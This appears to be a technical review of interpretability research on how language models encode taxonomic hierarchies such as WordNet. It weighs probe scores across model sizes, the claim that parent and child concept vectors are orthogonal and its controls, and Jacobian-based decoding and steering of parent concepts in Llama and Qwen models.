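Orhan and colleagues describe the scores as reaching a plateau in the Llama 2 models. Extending the Pythia trend of 0.04 per doubling predicts scores of 0.38 at 7 billion parameters and 0.42 at 13 billion. The 13-billion model scored almost exactly as predicted, and the 7-billion model scored higher than predicted. The evidence for a plateau is therefore one comparison between two models, and it could mean that the 7-billion model scored unusually high rather than that scores stopped rising with model size.

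The Llama 2 models also differ from Pythia in ways other than size. They trained on about 2 trillion tokens, compared with about 300 billion for Pythia. Their tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, has a smaller vocabulary, so it splits more nouns into pieces. The researchers also tuned the probe's learning rate separately for each family and used a rate twenty times higher for Llama 2. Any of these differences, as well as the number of parameters, could explain the jump from 0.29 to 0.42. The two Llama 2 models have the same tokenizer, amount of training data, and probe learning rate, so comparing them with each other gives better evidence about the effect of size.

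The probe's 200 dimensions are enough in principle for a score far above 0.42. An exact copy of a tree needs one dimension for every link, and WordNet has far more than 200 links, but a good rank correlation doesn't require an exact copy. In an exact copy, each word's vector has a 1 for every link between the word and the root and a 0 elsewhere, so the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. Randomly projecting these vectors into 200 dimensions changes each squared distance by about √(2/200), or 10%. If distances in the tree average 13 links with a standard deviation of 3, the correlation would still be about 0.9.

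Fitting the probe is a more plausible bottleneck. The matrix has about 819,000 adjustable numbers for Llama 2 7B and about a million for the 13-billion-parameter model, but the probe trains on only about 28,000 words. A larger matrix can fit more chance patterns in those words, which would lower its score on new ones. This could hide a real improvement from the smaller model to the larger one. One could test this by giving every model's probe the same number of inputs, or by checking whether additional training words improve the larger model's score more.

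### What a score of 0.41 leaves out

A correlation of 0.41 means that the probe's distances account for about a sixth of the variation in the WordNet ranking. Given two random pairs of test words whose WordNet distances differ, a probe with that correlation identifies the more distant pair about 64% of the time, if the distances are roughly bell-shaped. The figure is about 60% for the best Pythia model and 54% for the smallest, and guessing would give 50%.

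The method produced much higher scores when Orhan and colleagues used it to recover the grammatical structure of sentences. Pythia 1.4B scored 0.81 and Llama 2 13B scored 0.82. Part of each score is easy to get because neighbouring words are often grammatically linked, but the gap from the WordNet scores is still large. Grammar scores also levelled off at much smaller model sizes.

The shortfall may arise partly because most word pairs in a large vocabulary are only distantly related, like "dog" and "river", and getting their exact distance right would do little to improve a model's predictions. Nava and Wyart estimate that even words four links apart occur together barely more often than chance, so text carries almost no information about whether two words are ten links apart or fourteen. A model could represent every animal correctly relative to other animals and still get a modest overall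 score. The score also doesn't reveal whether the gain from 0.118 to 0.42 came from fine distinctions, as the theory predicts, or from better separation of broad categories.

### More data at a nearly fixed size

Comparing models of the same size but with different training would separate the effect of data from that of size. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, compared seven language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with versions of 7 to 11 billion parameters that had been trained further on images and text.

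The researchers gave both versions written descriptions of scenes, with no pictures. If a scene contained a dog, a question might ask whether there were any mammals. The models also had to answer four questions about wrong categories, such as fruit, and got credit only if all five answers were right. The image-trained model did better in six of the seven pairs.

When Qin and colleagues tested taxonomy directly, with questions such as "Is it true that a cat is an animal?", the two models in most pairs did about equally well, which suggests that neither had learned more taxonomy than the other. The distances between unembedding vectors were also nearly the same within each pair. Their rank correlation with WordNet was between 0.38 and 0.43 for all fourteen models and differed by at most 0.01 within a pair.

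The difference appeared when the models had to use the taxonomy in context. In the Qwen 2.5 pair, the researchers checked whether the activation for "dog" in the description was closer to the activation for "mammal" in the question than to those for the wrong categories. This relative closeness predicted correct answers better in the image-trained model. Image training therefore changed how the model applied its taxonomy to a question but barely changed the stored distances.

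The same figures are also relevant to the plateau because they suggest that, for models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, more text alone doesn't bring the stored distances closer to WordNet. Vicuna, a version of Llama 2 7B trained for conversation, had a correlation of 0.43. Llama 3.1 8B had 0.41, although its developers trained it on more than seven times as much text as Llama 2. Differences in vocabulary make this a rough comparison, and the scores come from a different layer and method than those of Orhan and colleagues.

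### Taxonomy questions by model size

Answers to taxonomy questions continue to improve well beyond 13 billion parameters. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, tested the language components of three Qwen 2.5 vision-language models, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the name of a species or object and asked it to choose the category at each higher level from four similar options. An item counted as correct only if the model chose correctly at every level. The general animal and plant species had five questions per item, so guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time. The table shows the percentage of items correct, with OpenAI's GPT-4o for comparison.

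| Taxonomy | 7B | 32B | 72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species | 52.1 | 67.9 | 83.1 | 96.9 |
| Plant species | 64.2 | 72.9 | 87.8 | 96.7 |
| Bird species | 63.9 | 90.6 | 93.0 | 98.8 |
| Animals, based on WordNet | 68.1 | 82.2 | 84.5 | 89.6 |
| Artefacts, based on WordNet | 35.1 | 41.9 | 41.2 | 42.3 |

Artefacts are the exception, with scores that stop rising at 32 billion parameters. Even GPT-4o, which answered almost every question about species correctly, got most artefacts wrong. Tan and colleagues note that WordNet's intermediate categories for artefacts are abstract and vague. In the raw data, for example, "instrument" and "musical instrument" appeared side by side under "device", an error the researchers corrected before testing. If vague categories are the cause, scores against WordNet can stop rising while a model's knowledge keeps improving, and this could also contribute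 to the plateau in internal distances.

All-or-nothing scoring also exaggerates differences between sizes. On the WordNet animals, Google's Gemma 2B got 1.1% of items fully right and Gemma 7B got 39.6%, but their scores averaged over individual levels were 42% and 85%. Training to follow instructions raised the smaller model to 16.7% fully right and lowered the larger one to 29.2%. Some of the apparent effect of size must therefore come from how well each model handles the question format.

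Babaei Giglou, Auer and D'Souza (2026), in *When Does Bigger Help?*, compared more sizes within one family. They gave models pairs of terms from four scientific taxonomies, together with the ten most similar entries that a search tool had found, and asked whether one term was a direct subtype of the other. They report F1, which combines the share of proposed links that are right (precision) with the share of true links that the model finds (recall). On a taxonomy of emotions and mental functioning, the Qwen 3.5 models scored as follows:

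- 9.0 at 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters
- 9.1 at 9 billion
- 15.2 at 27 billion
- 24.4 at 122 billion, of which the model uses 10 billion for each token

GPT-5.5, whose size OpenAI has not published, scored 42.0. The pattern was similar on the other three taxonomies, though scores were much lower on one about data science for materials research.

The three smallest models had identical precision and recall on this taxonomy, which suggests that they accepted nearly every proposed link. The larger models found no more true links, but they rejected more false ones. Scores rose with size here because larger models judged proposed links better, not because they recalled the taxonomy from memory. Size wasn't the only factor. Of two 27-billion-parameter models, the newer Qwen 3.6 scored 18.7 and Qwen 3.5 scored 15.2.

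### How far answers and distances agree

Answers and internal distances both improve with size overall, but over different ranges. The distances improve steadily among models too small to answer such questions reliably, then show no gain between 7 and 13 billion parameters. In the Qwen 3.5 family, answers barely change up to 9 billion parameters and then improve considerably. Better internal distances may be necessary but not sufficient for good answers. The contrast could also come from the choice of models, since none of these studies measured both distances and answers across the same series of sizes.

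Tan and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of Qwen at a single size, 7 billion parameters, with one classifier for each level of the plant taxonomy. Given only a species name, the classifiers placed the species almost perfectly at every level in the deeper layers, but the model's own answers were fully correct for only 64% of species. The researchers conclude that the model encodes the taxonomy but can't express it.

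That conclusion is probably too strong, because the classifiers learned part of the taxonomy from their own training. They trained on 2,508 species and were tested on 1,763 others from the same higher groups. Scientific names include the genus, as in *Panthera leo*, the lion, so a classifier that has learned the family of one *Panthera* species can assign another to the same family by recognising the first word. A control giving each genus a random family label would show how much recognising the genus contributes to the results.

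## The claim that parent and child concepts are orthogonal

Distances can't show which of two linked concepts is the parent, but Park and colleagues propose a geometric relation that can. In their account, the vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a second vector at right angles to it, which carries whatever distinguishes birds from other animals:

(bird − animal) · animal = 0

By Pythagoras's theorem, the child's vector is then longer than the parent's, so the relation fails if the two are swapped. Park and colleagues found this pattern across hundreds of WordNet concepts in two models. But much of the pattern also appears with meaningless lists of words, and wider models can pass the simplest version of the test more easily even if they have learned nothing more about animals.

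### Why changing bird to fish should leave "animal" alone

The argument starts from steering. Adding a vector v to a model's final activation changes the log-odds between two tokens y₁ and y₀ by

v · (unembedding(y₁) − unembedding(y₀))

whatever the preceding text was. A vector for "animal" should raise the odds of animal words against other words. Park and colleagues also require it to leave narrower distinctions alone. If adding it favoured birds over fish, it would be a mixture of "animal" and "bird". Likewise, a push from bird to fish should change the kind of animal without changing the odds that the next word names an animal at all.

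Adding the animal vector must not change the odds of "owl" against "trout", so both words need the same inner product with it. The same goes for any two animal words, and for any two words that don't name animals. Park and colleagues choose the origin so that the inner product is 0 for all non-animals, and set the vector's length so that every animal word projects onto its tip.

The difference bird − animal has an inner product of 0 with every non-animal, one value with all birds, and another with all other animals. Adding it therefore only changes the odds of birds against other animals. The animal vector must not change those odds, so the two vectors control independent things.

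Getting from "independent" to "at right angles" requires a choice of how to measure angles, because the model's predictions don't settle it. One can stretch the unembedding vectors along some axis and shrink the activations to match, and every prediction stays the same. Park and colleagues use an inner product that makes independently variable concepts perpendicular, such as male versus female and French versus English. They estimate it by whitening the unembedding vectors γ:

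g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) · (γ(y) − mean of γ)

After whitening, the vocabulary has the same spread in every direction. The same reasoning predicts that "animal" is perpendicular to bird − fish, and that each step down the tree is perpendicular to the step above it. All of this assumes that exact concept vectors exist, but Park and colleagues expect training to produce only approximate ones. An experiment is therefore needed to measure how closely real models follow the theorem.

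### Tests on Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B

Park and colleagues ran their main tests on Gemma 2B (width 2,048) and repeated the noun tests on Llama 3 8B (width 4,096). They used every WordNet concept with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which gave 593 noun and 364 verb concepts. A concept's words include everything below it in WordNet, so "dog" counts towards both "mammal" and "animal".

The researchers estimated each concept vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which the concept's words lie far from the origin but close to one another. With 50 words and 2,048 dimensions, such a direction is easy to find by chance, so they fitted each vector on 70% of the words and tested it on the rest. On a scale where 0 is the origin and 1 is the tip of the vector, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers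 shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words also averaged about 0. The vectors therefore capture something that a category's words share.

The steering results are harder to interpret. Adding a vector of length 1 pointing from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The theory predicts that the log-odds of reptiles against mammals won't change for any pair of words. The average change was only −0.06, but the standard deviation across pairs was 1.22, enough to multiply or divide the odds of a typical pair by more than three. Whitening gives the vocabulary a standard deviation of 1 along every direction, so a random vector of the same length would also produce an average change near 0, with a spread of about 1.41 between arbitrary words. The small average effect on reptiles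 and mammals is therefore uninformative, unlike the large effect on animals and plants.

In Gemma, the cosine between child − parent and parent was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy, as the orthogonality claim predicts. Llama 3 8B gave largely similar results, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to reveal a trend with size. Without whitening, the cosines in Gemma were no longer close to 0. The prediction has also failed on mathematical concepts, as a later section describes.

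### The objection from nonsense categories

Critics ran the same code on made-up categories, each containing about a hundred unrelated words, and got plots much like those for animals. They also got similar plots from a random, untrained unembedding matrix. They concluded that whitening and high dimension are enough to produce the orthogonality.

In a whitened space of width d, word vectors have an average squared length of d, and two different words typically have an inner product of about √d. Their cosine is therefore typically about 1/√d, the same as for random directions. For Gemma 2B, this is about 0.022. This follows from the definition of whitening, so it holds even for an untrained model.

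Near-orthogonality between random vectors doesn't explain the result on its own, though. If a child and a parent were unrelated vectors of equal length, child − parent would be at a cosine of −1/√2, or −0.71, to the parent. What brings the cosine up to 0 is that the child's words are also among the parent's. Park, the lead author, gave an example in reply to the critics. The "child" is the list dog, sandwich, running, and the "parent" has the same three words plus France, scientist, diamond. Suppose the six word vectors have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular, and each concept vector is the average of its words. Then:

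- parent · parent = 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6
- child · parent = 3 × (1/3) × (1/6) = 1/6
- (child − parent) · parent = 1/6 − 1/6 = 0

The two lists satisfy the prediction exactly, although neither means anything.

The test is also easier to interpret when concept vectors are averages. In that case, (bird − animal) · animal is 0 exactly when bird words lie as far along the animal vector, on average, as animal words in general. A random subset of any word list approximately meets this condition. Bird words might not, if the model's vectors represented birds as less animal-like than other animals. Linear discriminant analysis doesn't compute plain averages, but Park and colleagues say its vectors are similar enough for the same explanation to apply.

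The two-dimensional plots have a related problem, because their axes are computed from the same words that the plots display. For N random words in a d-dimensional whitened space, each word lies about √(d/N) standard deviations along the direction of their average. A nonsense category of 100 words in Gemma 2B would therefore be separated from the rest of the vocabulary by about 4.5 standard deviations. The separation would vanish for words left out of the average.

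A weaker example from the critics was a plot in which "joy" and "sadness" appeared perpendicular, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Park replied that the critics had plotted vectors for sadness and for emotions in general, without estimating one for joy. When vectors for both joy and sadness were estimated, their cosine was 0.22. A positive value fits the theory, in which joy and sadness share the vector for "emotion" and their opposition lies in the difference joy − sadness.

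The critics also challenged the claim that a set of categories forms a polytope, a solid with one corner per category. Park and colleagues represent mammal, bird, reptile and fish, for example, as a tetrahedron. But any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, and four random vectors in 2,048 dimensions practically never lie in one plane. The stronger prediction is that each category's words cluster at its corner, which they do only loosely in Gemma.

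### Controls with random parents and shuffled words

Park and colleagues responded with more controls. In one, they replaced each parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the cosine moved far from 0. This is expected because unrelated vectors of equal length give −0.71. The control shows that a child is related to its parent, but not whether that relation comes from meaning or from shared words.

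Another control shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words but kept the word lists, as in Park's example. Orthogonality remained, which confirms that shared words are enough to produce it. The researchers then drew a separate 70% sample of words for each concept, so that a child's sample was no longer a subset of its parent's. Parent and child stayed close to orthogonal with the real vectors, but their cosine moved to around −0.2 with the shuffled ones.

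The size of that shift follows from the sampling. With averages of random vectors, the expected cosine at any width is −0.24 when the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.14 when it has five times as many. The real vectors don't show the shift because bird words outside the animal sample still lie about as far along the animal vector as words inside it. This is the best evidence for the claim, although it overlaps with the earlier finding that concept vectors generalise to held-out words. The control also removes only some of the shared words, since about 70% of a child's sample still appears in its parent's.

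Sibling concepts such as "bird" and "mammal" offer a cleaner comparison because they share few words. In Gemma, siblings had similar vectors, and the overall pattern of cosines resembled WordNet's distances. After shuffling, siblings became almost perpendicular, while parents and children remained similar because of their shared words. The similarity between siblings must therefore come from what the model learned.

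### Orthogonality from co-occurrence alone

The model may still have learned nothing about hierarchy as such, since Nava and Wyart's co-occurrence model reproduces the orthogonality. It does so even with separate 70% samples, whereas randomly chosen parents again give cosines far from 0. Park and colleagues' theorem requires exact right angles, but the angles weren't exactly 90 degrees even without noise.

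We can get approximate numbers by applying the fitted co-occurrence curve to the organism tree from the earlier sections. We define the vector for "animal" as the average of the word vectors for "animal", "bird" and "fish", and the vector for "plant" as the average of those for "plant", "flower" and "tree". The vector for "bird" is its own word vector.

| Assumed parent of "bird" | Cosine of bird − parent with parent |
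|---|---|
| animal (average of animal, bird, fish) | −0.04 |
| plant (average of plant, flower, tree) | −0.56 |
| animal without "bird" (average of animal, fish) | −0.51 |

The true parent looks almost perfectly orthogonal, unlike the wrong one, but it scores nearly as badly once "bird" is left out of the animal average. Shared words matter less in the actual tests, where categories have 50 or more words and no single word affects the average much. Still, the example shows that such a test can give the expected answer even if no mechanism makes parents and children orthogonal.

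### How width makes the test look cleaner

The typical cosine expected by chance between random vectors also shrinks as models get wider, from 0.022 in Gemma 2B to 0.011 in Llama 3 70B, which has a width of 8,192. Cosines computed from shuffled parent and child lists have the same spread around 0, as long as the parent's list includes the child's.

Suppose a study counts a pair as orthogonal if its cosine is within 0.02 of zero. About 63% of nonsense pairs would pass at a width of 2,048, and about 93% would pass at 8,192. The wider model would appear to have a far more orderly hierarchy even if neither model had learned anything. Its plots would also look better, because the separation of a 100-word nonsense category doubles from 4.5 to 9 standard deviations.

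This could mislead anyone who uses the geometry to rank models. For example, *Ontologies in Language Model Unembedding Matrices* builds on the geometry to propose three scores for a model's "ontological maturity". The first is the average cosine between test words and concept vectors. A change in such a score between two model widths is hard to interpret without knowing how much the chance level changed.

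### How many dimensions one tree needs

Perhaps small models simply lack the room for so many right angles. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, calculated a minimum. Suppose a tree has L levels and every parent has b children, equally far apart and satisfying the orthogonality rule. Each level adds a right-angle condition that uses up one dimension, and b equally spaced siblings need b − 1 more. The width d must therefore satisfy

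d ≥ L + b − 1

The part of WordNet they use for images has 14 levels and at most 25 children per parent, so the minimum is 38 dimensions. CLIP, the image and text model they study, has 768.

This minimum is much lower than the number of dimensions in Nava and Wyart's theory, which gives every split its own. For a tree with seven levels of three-way branching, which has 2,187 concepts at the bottom, the formula requires only 9 dimensions, while keeping every split on a separate axis would require 2,187. The formula requires fewer because it allows unrelated branches to share axes, so the direction from bird to fish could also be the direction from flower to tree. Meeting the minimum is necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that a model with 38 dimensions could represent WordNet well, especially alongside everything else in its vocabulary. Still, the low minimum means that the right angles required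 by a single taxonomy can't explain why a model would need thousands of dimensions.

Nguyen and colleagues also report near-orthogonality in CLIP's image vectors. But they computed each parent as the average of its children, which forces (child − parent) · parent to average exactly 0 across each parent's children. Only variation between siblings could therefore have contradicted the prediction.

### Testing inclusion instead of angles

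A different kind of test is whether a model's vectors can predict which concept includes which. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) defines a concept by its attributes, such as "has feathers" or "lays eggs". Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and a word has the attribute if its vector lies beyond the threshold in that direction. A concept is the region where all its attributes hold. Adding attributes makes the region smaller, so the region for "eagle" lies inside the region for "bird". The regions form a lattice, where any two concepts have a broadest common subconcept and a narrowest common superconcept. A concept in a lattice can have several parents, as in WordNet.

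In practice the boundaries are fuzzy. Xiong gives each concept a profile a, which lists its average projection on every attribute direction, scaled to length 1. The score for "A is a kind of B" is a weighted average over attributes m:

inclusion(A in B) = Σ wₘ · σ(aₘ) / Σ wₘ, with wₘ = log(1 + exp(bₘ))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a projection into a number between 0 and 1, and the weights are larger for attributes that are strong in B's profile b. For example, if "animal" has the profile (1, 0) on the attributes "breathes" and "has feathers", and "bird" has (0.71, 0.71), then "a bird is an animal" scores 0.67 and "an animal is a bird" scores 0.62. The correct statement scores slightly higher, whereas a symmetric measure would give both the same score.

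Xiong tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B with five parts of WordNet: animals, plants, food, events and cognition. The inclusion score predicted "is a kind of" links with F1 scores of 57 to 77, compared with 51 to 67 for a simpler method based on average vectors and 33 to 51 for a random baseline. It beat the simpler method in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and WordNet part, all except Mistral on plants.

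Xiong also compared Llama 3 models from 3 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models did slightly better on animals, plants and food, and considerably better on events and cognition. This might mean that larger size mostly helps with abstract categories, whose attributes are harder to observe. However, the models come from more than one release, so they differ in training as well as size.

Predicting links has two advantages over measuring angles for comparing models: the predictions can be marked right or wrong, and the attribute directions don't come from the parent–child links they are used to predict. But GPT-4o chose the attributes and labelled the words, so a larger Llama model might score higher partly because it matches GPT-4o more closely. A wider model also has more coordinates for fitting each attribute direction. And a concept could score well as a parent just because its name is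 a general word, a shortcut that also affects probes.

### What a comparison across sizes would need

A fair comparison would start with the same concepts and words for every model. Park and colleagues' minimum of 50 words per concept selects different concepts in different vocabularies, and Gemma's vocabulary is twice the size of Llama 3's. Models from one family with a common tokenizer and common training data would avoid most of this problem.

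Each model would also need its own shuffled control, using the same samples of words as the real test, so that researchers could compare its cosines with the chance level at its width. The most useful wrong parents are concepts from the same domain with similar depth and number of words. For example, "plant" is a harder test for "bird" than a random concept. For Xiong's method, the equivalent control is to shuffle the attribute labels and refit the directions at every model size.

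Researchers should report results both with and without whitening, because a trend that appears only after whitening could come from the way they measure angles. The orthogonality of parent and child concepts depends on whitening, whereas Nava and Wyart found the same order of broad and fine splits in Gemma's unembedding vectors with and without it.

Shared words are the easiest problem to remove. Researchers could estimate the animal vector from animals other than birds, then project words for birds and for other animals left out of the estimate onto it. The average projection for birds divided by the average for the other left-out animals should be about 1 if birds are as animal-like as the rest. Replacing the birds with words unrelated to animals should give about 0. Neither value depends on the model's width, so a difference between a small and a large model would be more likely to reflect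 what the two had learned.

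## Reading and changing parent concepts in Llama and Qwen models

Park and colleagues looked for parent concepts in the unembedding vectors. Sakata and colleagues looked in the middle layers instead and tested whether editing the concepts changes a model's answers. They compared two Llama models and two Qwen models, and in both pairs the smaller model did better on both tests. These results don't establish a decline with size, because two of the four differences reverse under another prompt, and the larger Qwen model is easier to steer than the smaller one when the directions come from a simpler method.

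### From a child's activation to a parent's direction

The study covers taxonomies of locations, research topics, persons, organisations and organisms. The largest has about 28,000 places, and the smallest has 224 people with 35 occupations. For each model, the researchers kept only the links it identified correctly in a multiple-choice question. The tests therefore measure how a model encodes those links, not how many it can identify.

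The method is adapted from Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2024). Each prompt contains five solved examples and then asks for the parent of a new item. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers take the child's activation s at layer 12, on the last token of its name, and the parent's activation o at layer 21. They approximate what the model computes between the two as a linear map:

o ≈ W s + b

W is the model's Jacobian averaged over eight prompts. The Jacobian is a matrix that lists how much each coordinate of o changes when a coordinate of s changes slightly. Each domain and level has its own map, so Tokyo → Japan and Japan → Eastern Asia use different maps.

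Applying the map in reverse gives a direction in the space of child activations that stands for "part of Japan":

v = W†(o − b)

The researchers average this over examples with the same parent and scale the result to length 1. W† is a low-rank inverse of W that keeps only the directions on which W acts most strongly, 160 out of 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B. An exact inverse would magnify errors along the weak directions, because it divides by each direction's strength. Along a direction of strength 0.01, an error of 0.05 in o would become an error of 5 in v.

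The researchers fitted and tested their maps on different branches of each taxonomy. For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa, so the map used to place Tokyo was never fitted on an Asian city. This is a harder test than that of Orhan and colleagues, who trained their probe on close relatives of every test word.

### Reading and editing Tokyo

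The method decodes Tokyo's parent by taking the inner product of Tokyo's activation with each candidate country's vector and choosing the country with the largest result. The answer is correct if that country is Japan. The same procedure then tests Japan → Eastern Asia and Eastern Asia → Asia, and accuracy is averaged over the levels. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method got all three links right for Cairo. For Leping, a Chinese city, it wrongly chose India as the country but got Eastern Asia and Asia right.

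To move Tokyo to France, the researchers edit the activation on its last token in every layer:

h ← h + β‖h‖(v_France − v_Japan)

The constant β sets the strength of the edit. This edit failed in Llama 3.1 8B, and Japan remained the top answer. A similar edit that moved the Indian city of Silvassa to Japan succeeded.

Two simpler methods did worse than the inverse map on this model. Input averaging uses the mean activation of a parent's children as the parent's vector, and the other method uses the weights of a linear classifier. Averaged over the five domains, decoding accuracy was 0.75 for the inverse map, 0.55 for the classifier and 0.40 for input averaging. Steering success was 0.56, 0.35 and 0.16, respectively. The classifier did worse than the inverse map even though it was trained on some of the test data. This overlap was necessary because the classifier can't predict a label that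 wasn't in its training data.

Shuffling the parents reduced decoding accuracy to almost nothing, as the first section described. Random directions of the same length steered successfully in less than 0.4% of cases for three of the models and 1.4% for Qwen3 14B. Chance is this low because the models start from the correct answer, so a vector with no effect scores 0 rather than 50%. The other two methods are therefore the more demanding comparison.

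### Scores at four sizes

The "multiple choice" columns below cover only examples that all four models answered correctly. The "sentence" columns use lines such as "Osaka is part of Japan" instead of multiple-choice questions, and each model's scores there cover only the examples that model answered correctly. Every figure is a plain average of the study's scores for the five domains.

| Model | Decoding, multiple choice | Steering, multiple choice | Decoding, sentence | Steering, sentence |
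|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

With multiple-choice prompts, both scores are lower in the larger model of each family, but the size of the drop varies by domain. From the smaller to the larger Qwen model, for example, the steering score stays at 0.55 for locations but drops from 0.35 to 0.12 for organisms.

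With sentence prompts, the larger Llama model becomes easier to steer than the smaller one, and the larger Qwen model becomes slightly easier to decode. The choice of examples also affects the comparison. When multiple-choice prompts use each model's own examples, the two Llama models score almost the same on steering, at 0.57 and 0.56.

Only the drop in steering success between the Qwen models with the inverse map looks robust so far. With input averaging, success instead rises with size, from 0.24 to 0.31 on multiple-choice prompts and from 0.54 to 0.57 on sentences. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations behind Qwen3 14B's predictions may not be linear. But input averaging is also a linear edit, and it steers this model slightly better than the inverse map does on locations and organisms, so at least part of the drop must come from the inverse map missing directions that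 work.

The smaller Llama model was also made from the larger one it is compared with. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), the company removed parts of Llama 3.1 8B to make the 3-billion-parameter model, then trained it on the outputs of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models. A small model trained from scratch might score differently. Training to follow instructions also has about as much effect as size does. It lowered the decoding score by 0.04 and the steering score by 0.10 in the smaller Llama model, and by 0.05 and 0.07 in the larger one.

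The researchers also tuned the layers and the rank of the inverse separately for each model. The best map spans three layers in Llama 3.2 3B and nine in Llama 3.1 8B, which could favour the smaller model because a linear approximation should work better over a shorter span. This explanation doesn't fit the Qwen models, where the map spans seven layers in the smaller model and three in the larger.

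With only two pairs, a score would be lower for the larger model in both pairs a quarter of the time even if size had no effect. The comparison also includes only places that all four models got right, so it leaves out the additional places that the larger models have learned. Llama 3.2 3B answered 20,820 of the questions about individual places correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B answered 25,037. Larger models could therefore have a more complete taxonomy without each link being easier to read.

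### What a failed linear map means

The Jacobian method comes from *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), which also found relations that the method couldn't capture. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear approximation reproduced more than 6% of its answers. The researchers concluded that the model computes them in a more complicated, non-linear way.

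A different fitting method can change that conclusion. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) used more examples per relation and fitted a map from the subject's activation directly to the answer's unembedding vector. The answers' unembedding vectors were then linearly readable, contrary to the 2023 study's finding. A map estimated from eight prompts could fail on Qwen3 14B for a similar reason.

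A map that works may also capture little about the relation itself. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) estimated a map from prompts that didn't mention any relation. This map ranked the model's answers highly for exactly those relations that the Jacobian method captures well. The researchers think that method works when the subject readily evokes the answer. If so, the map from Tokyo to Japan may capture a strong association between the two names and little about the relation "part of". Linear access would then depend on how often names occur together in text, as Merullo and colleagues found. Sakata and colleagues see a hint of this in their data, where edits succeed somewhat more often for popular concepts, but the correlations are only 0.13 to 0.22.

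### Decodable information and used information

A model may contain information that it doesn't use for a given answer. Suppose activations have two coordinates, with Tokyo at (1, 1) and Paris at (−1, −1), and the model picks the country from the first coordinate alone. A probe on the second coordinate would also separate the two cities perfectly, because the coordinates always agree in ordinary text. If an edit moves Tokyo to (1, −1), the probe gives France but the model still answers Japan.

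Real models show this gap between decoding and steering when a map from one domain is applied to another. In Llama 3.1 8B, decoding accuracy stayed fairly high for many pairs of domains, but steering success dropped sharply, and for some pairs the edits almost never worked. Someone who checked only decoding accuracy would wrongly conclude that the map transfers. Gangloff reports a related gap between concept vectors and probes in mathematics.

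Success also depends on which layers are edited. Editing layers 1 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 40% of cases, layers 12 to 21 in 4%, and layers 21 to 30 in 0.2%. Yet the researchers read the parent from layer 12. A likely explanation is that attention copies the information from Tokyo's position to the position where the model produces its answer. After that, the information is still readable at Tokyo's position, but changing it there rarely changes the answer.

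Steering is in one respect an easier test than decoding, because the target parent only has to beat the original parent, whereas in decoding the correct parent has to beat all the others. The difference between the two scores therefore doesn't measure how much information goes unused. With input averaging and sentence prompts, Qwen3 14B scored 0.43 on decoding locations and 0.79 on steering them.

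### Separate subspaces with a similar shape

Scores followed a similar pattern in all four models, peaking when the inverse map kept 128 dimensions for Llama 3.2 3B, 160 for Llama 3.1 8B, 192 for Qwen3 8B and 256 for Qwen3 14B, or 4–5% of each model's width. This could mean that larger models devote more dimensions to hierarchy, although the two 8-billion-parameter models have the same width and peaked at different numbers of dimensions. The peak also depends on noise, because it marks the point where further dimensions add more error than information. Fitting the map on more prompts might therefore increase the best number of dimensions.

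Sakata and colleagues measured how much the subspaces used by two maps overlap, from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. Two random 160-dimensional subspaces in Llama 3.1 8B would overlap by about 0.04. Subspaces from different domains consistently overlapped less than those from the same domain, which helps to explain why edits don't transfer between domains.

The concept vectors in each domain form a similar shape within that domain's own subspace. Vectors for places in Africa cluster together, as do those for Asia, and within a cluster they separate by depth in the hierarchy. To compare these shapes without matching individual concepts, the researchers used persistent homology, which grows a ball around each point and records when groups of points merge and when loops form and close. These records differed by 0.3 to 2.5 between most pairs of hierarchical domains, but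 by about 4.3 between a hierarchical domain and nouns sampled from sources such as film reviews.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. The hierarchical points are vectors of length 1 that have passed through the inverse map, while the film-review nouns they are compared with are represented by activations taken directly from the model. Unless the researchers also rescaled those activations, the difference in length alone could produce a large distance. Applying the same procedure to the film-review nouns would be a fairer control.

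### Edits to higher ancestors

If a model used its taxonomy to answer questions, moving Tokyo to France should also move it to Europe, while moving it to South Korea should leave it in Asia. Sakata and colleagues tested this by changing only the direct parent and then asking about each ancestor in a separate prompt. These are the results for 361 places in Llama 3.1 8B:

| New country | Country | Region | Continent |
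|---|---|---|---|
| in the same region | 42% changed | 85% kept | 85% kept |
| in another region of the same continent | 32% changed | 55% changed | 85% kept |
| on another continent | 30% changed | 56% changed | 63% changed |

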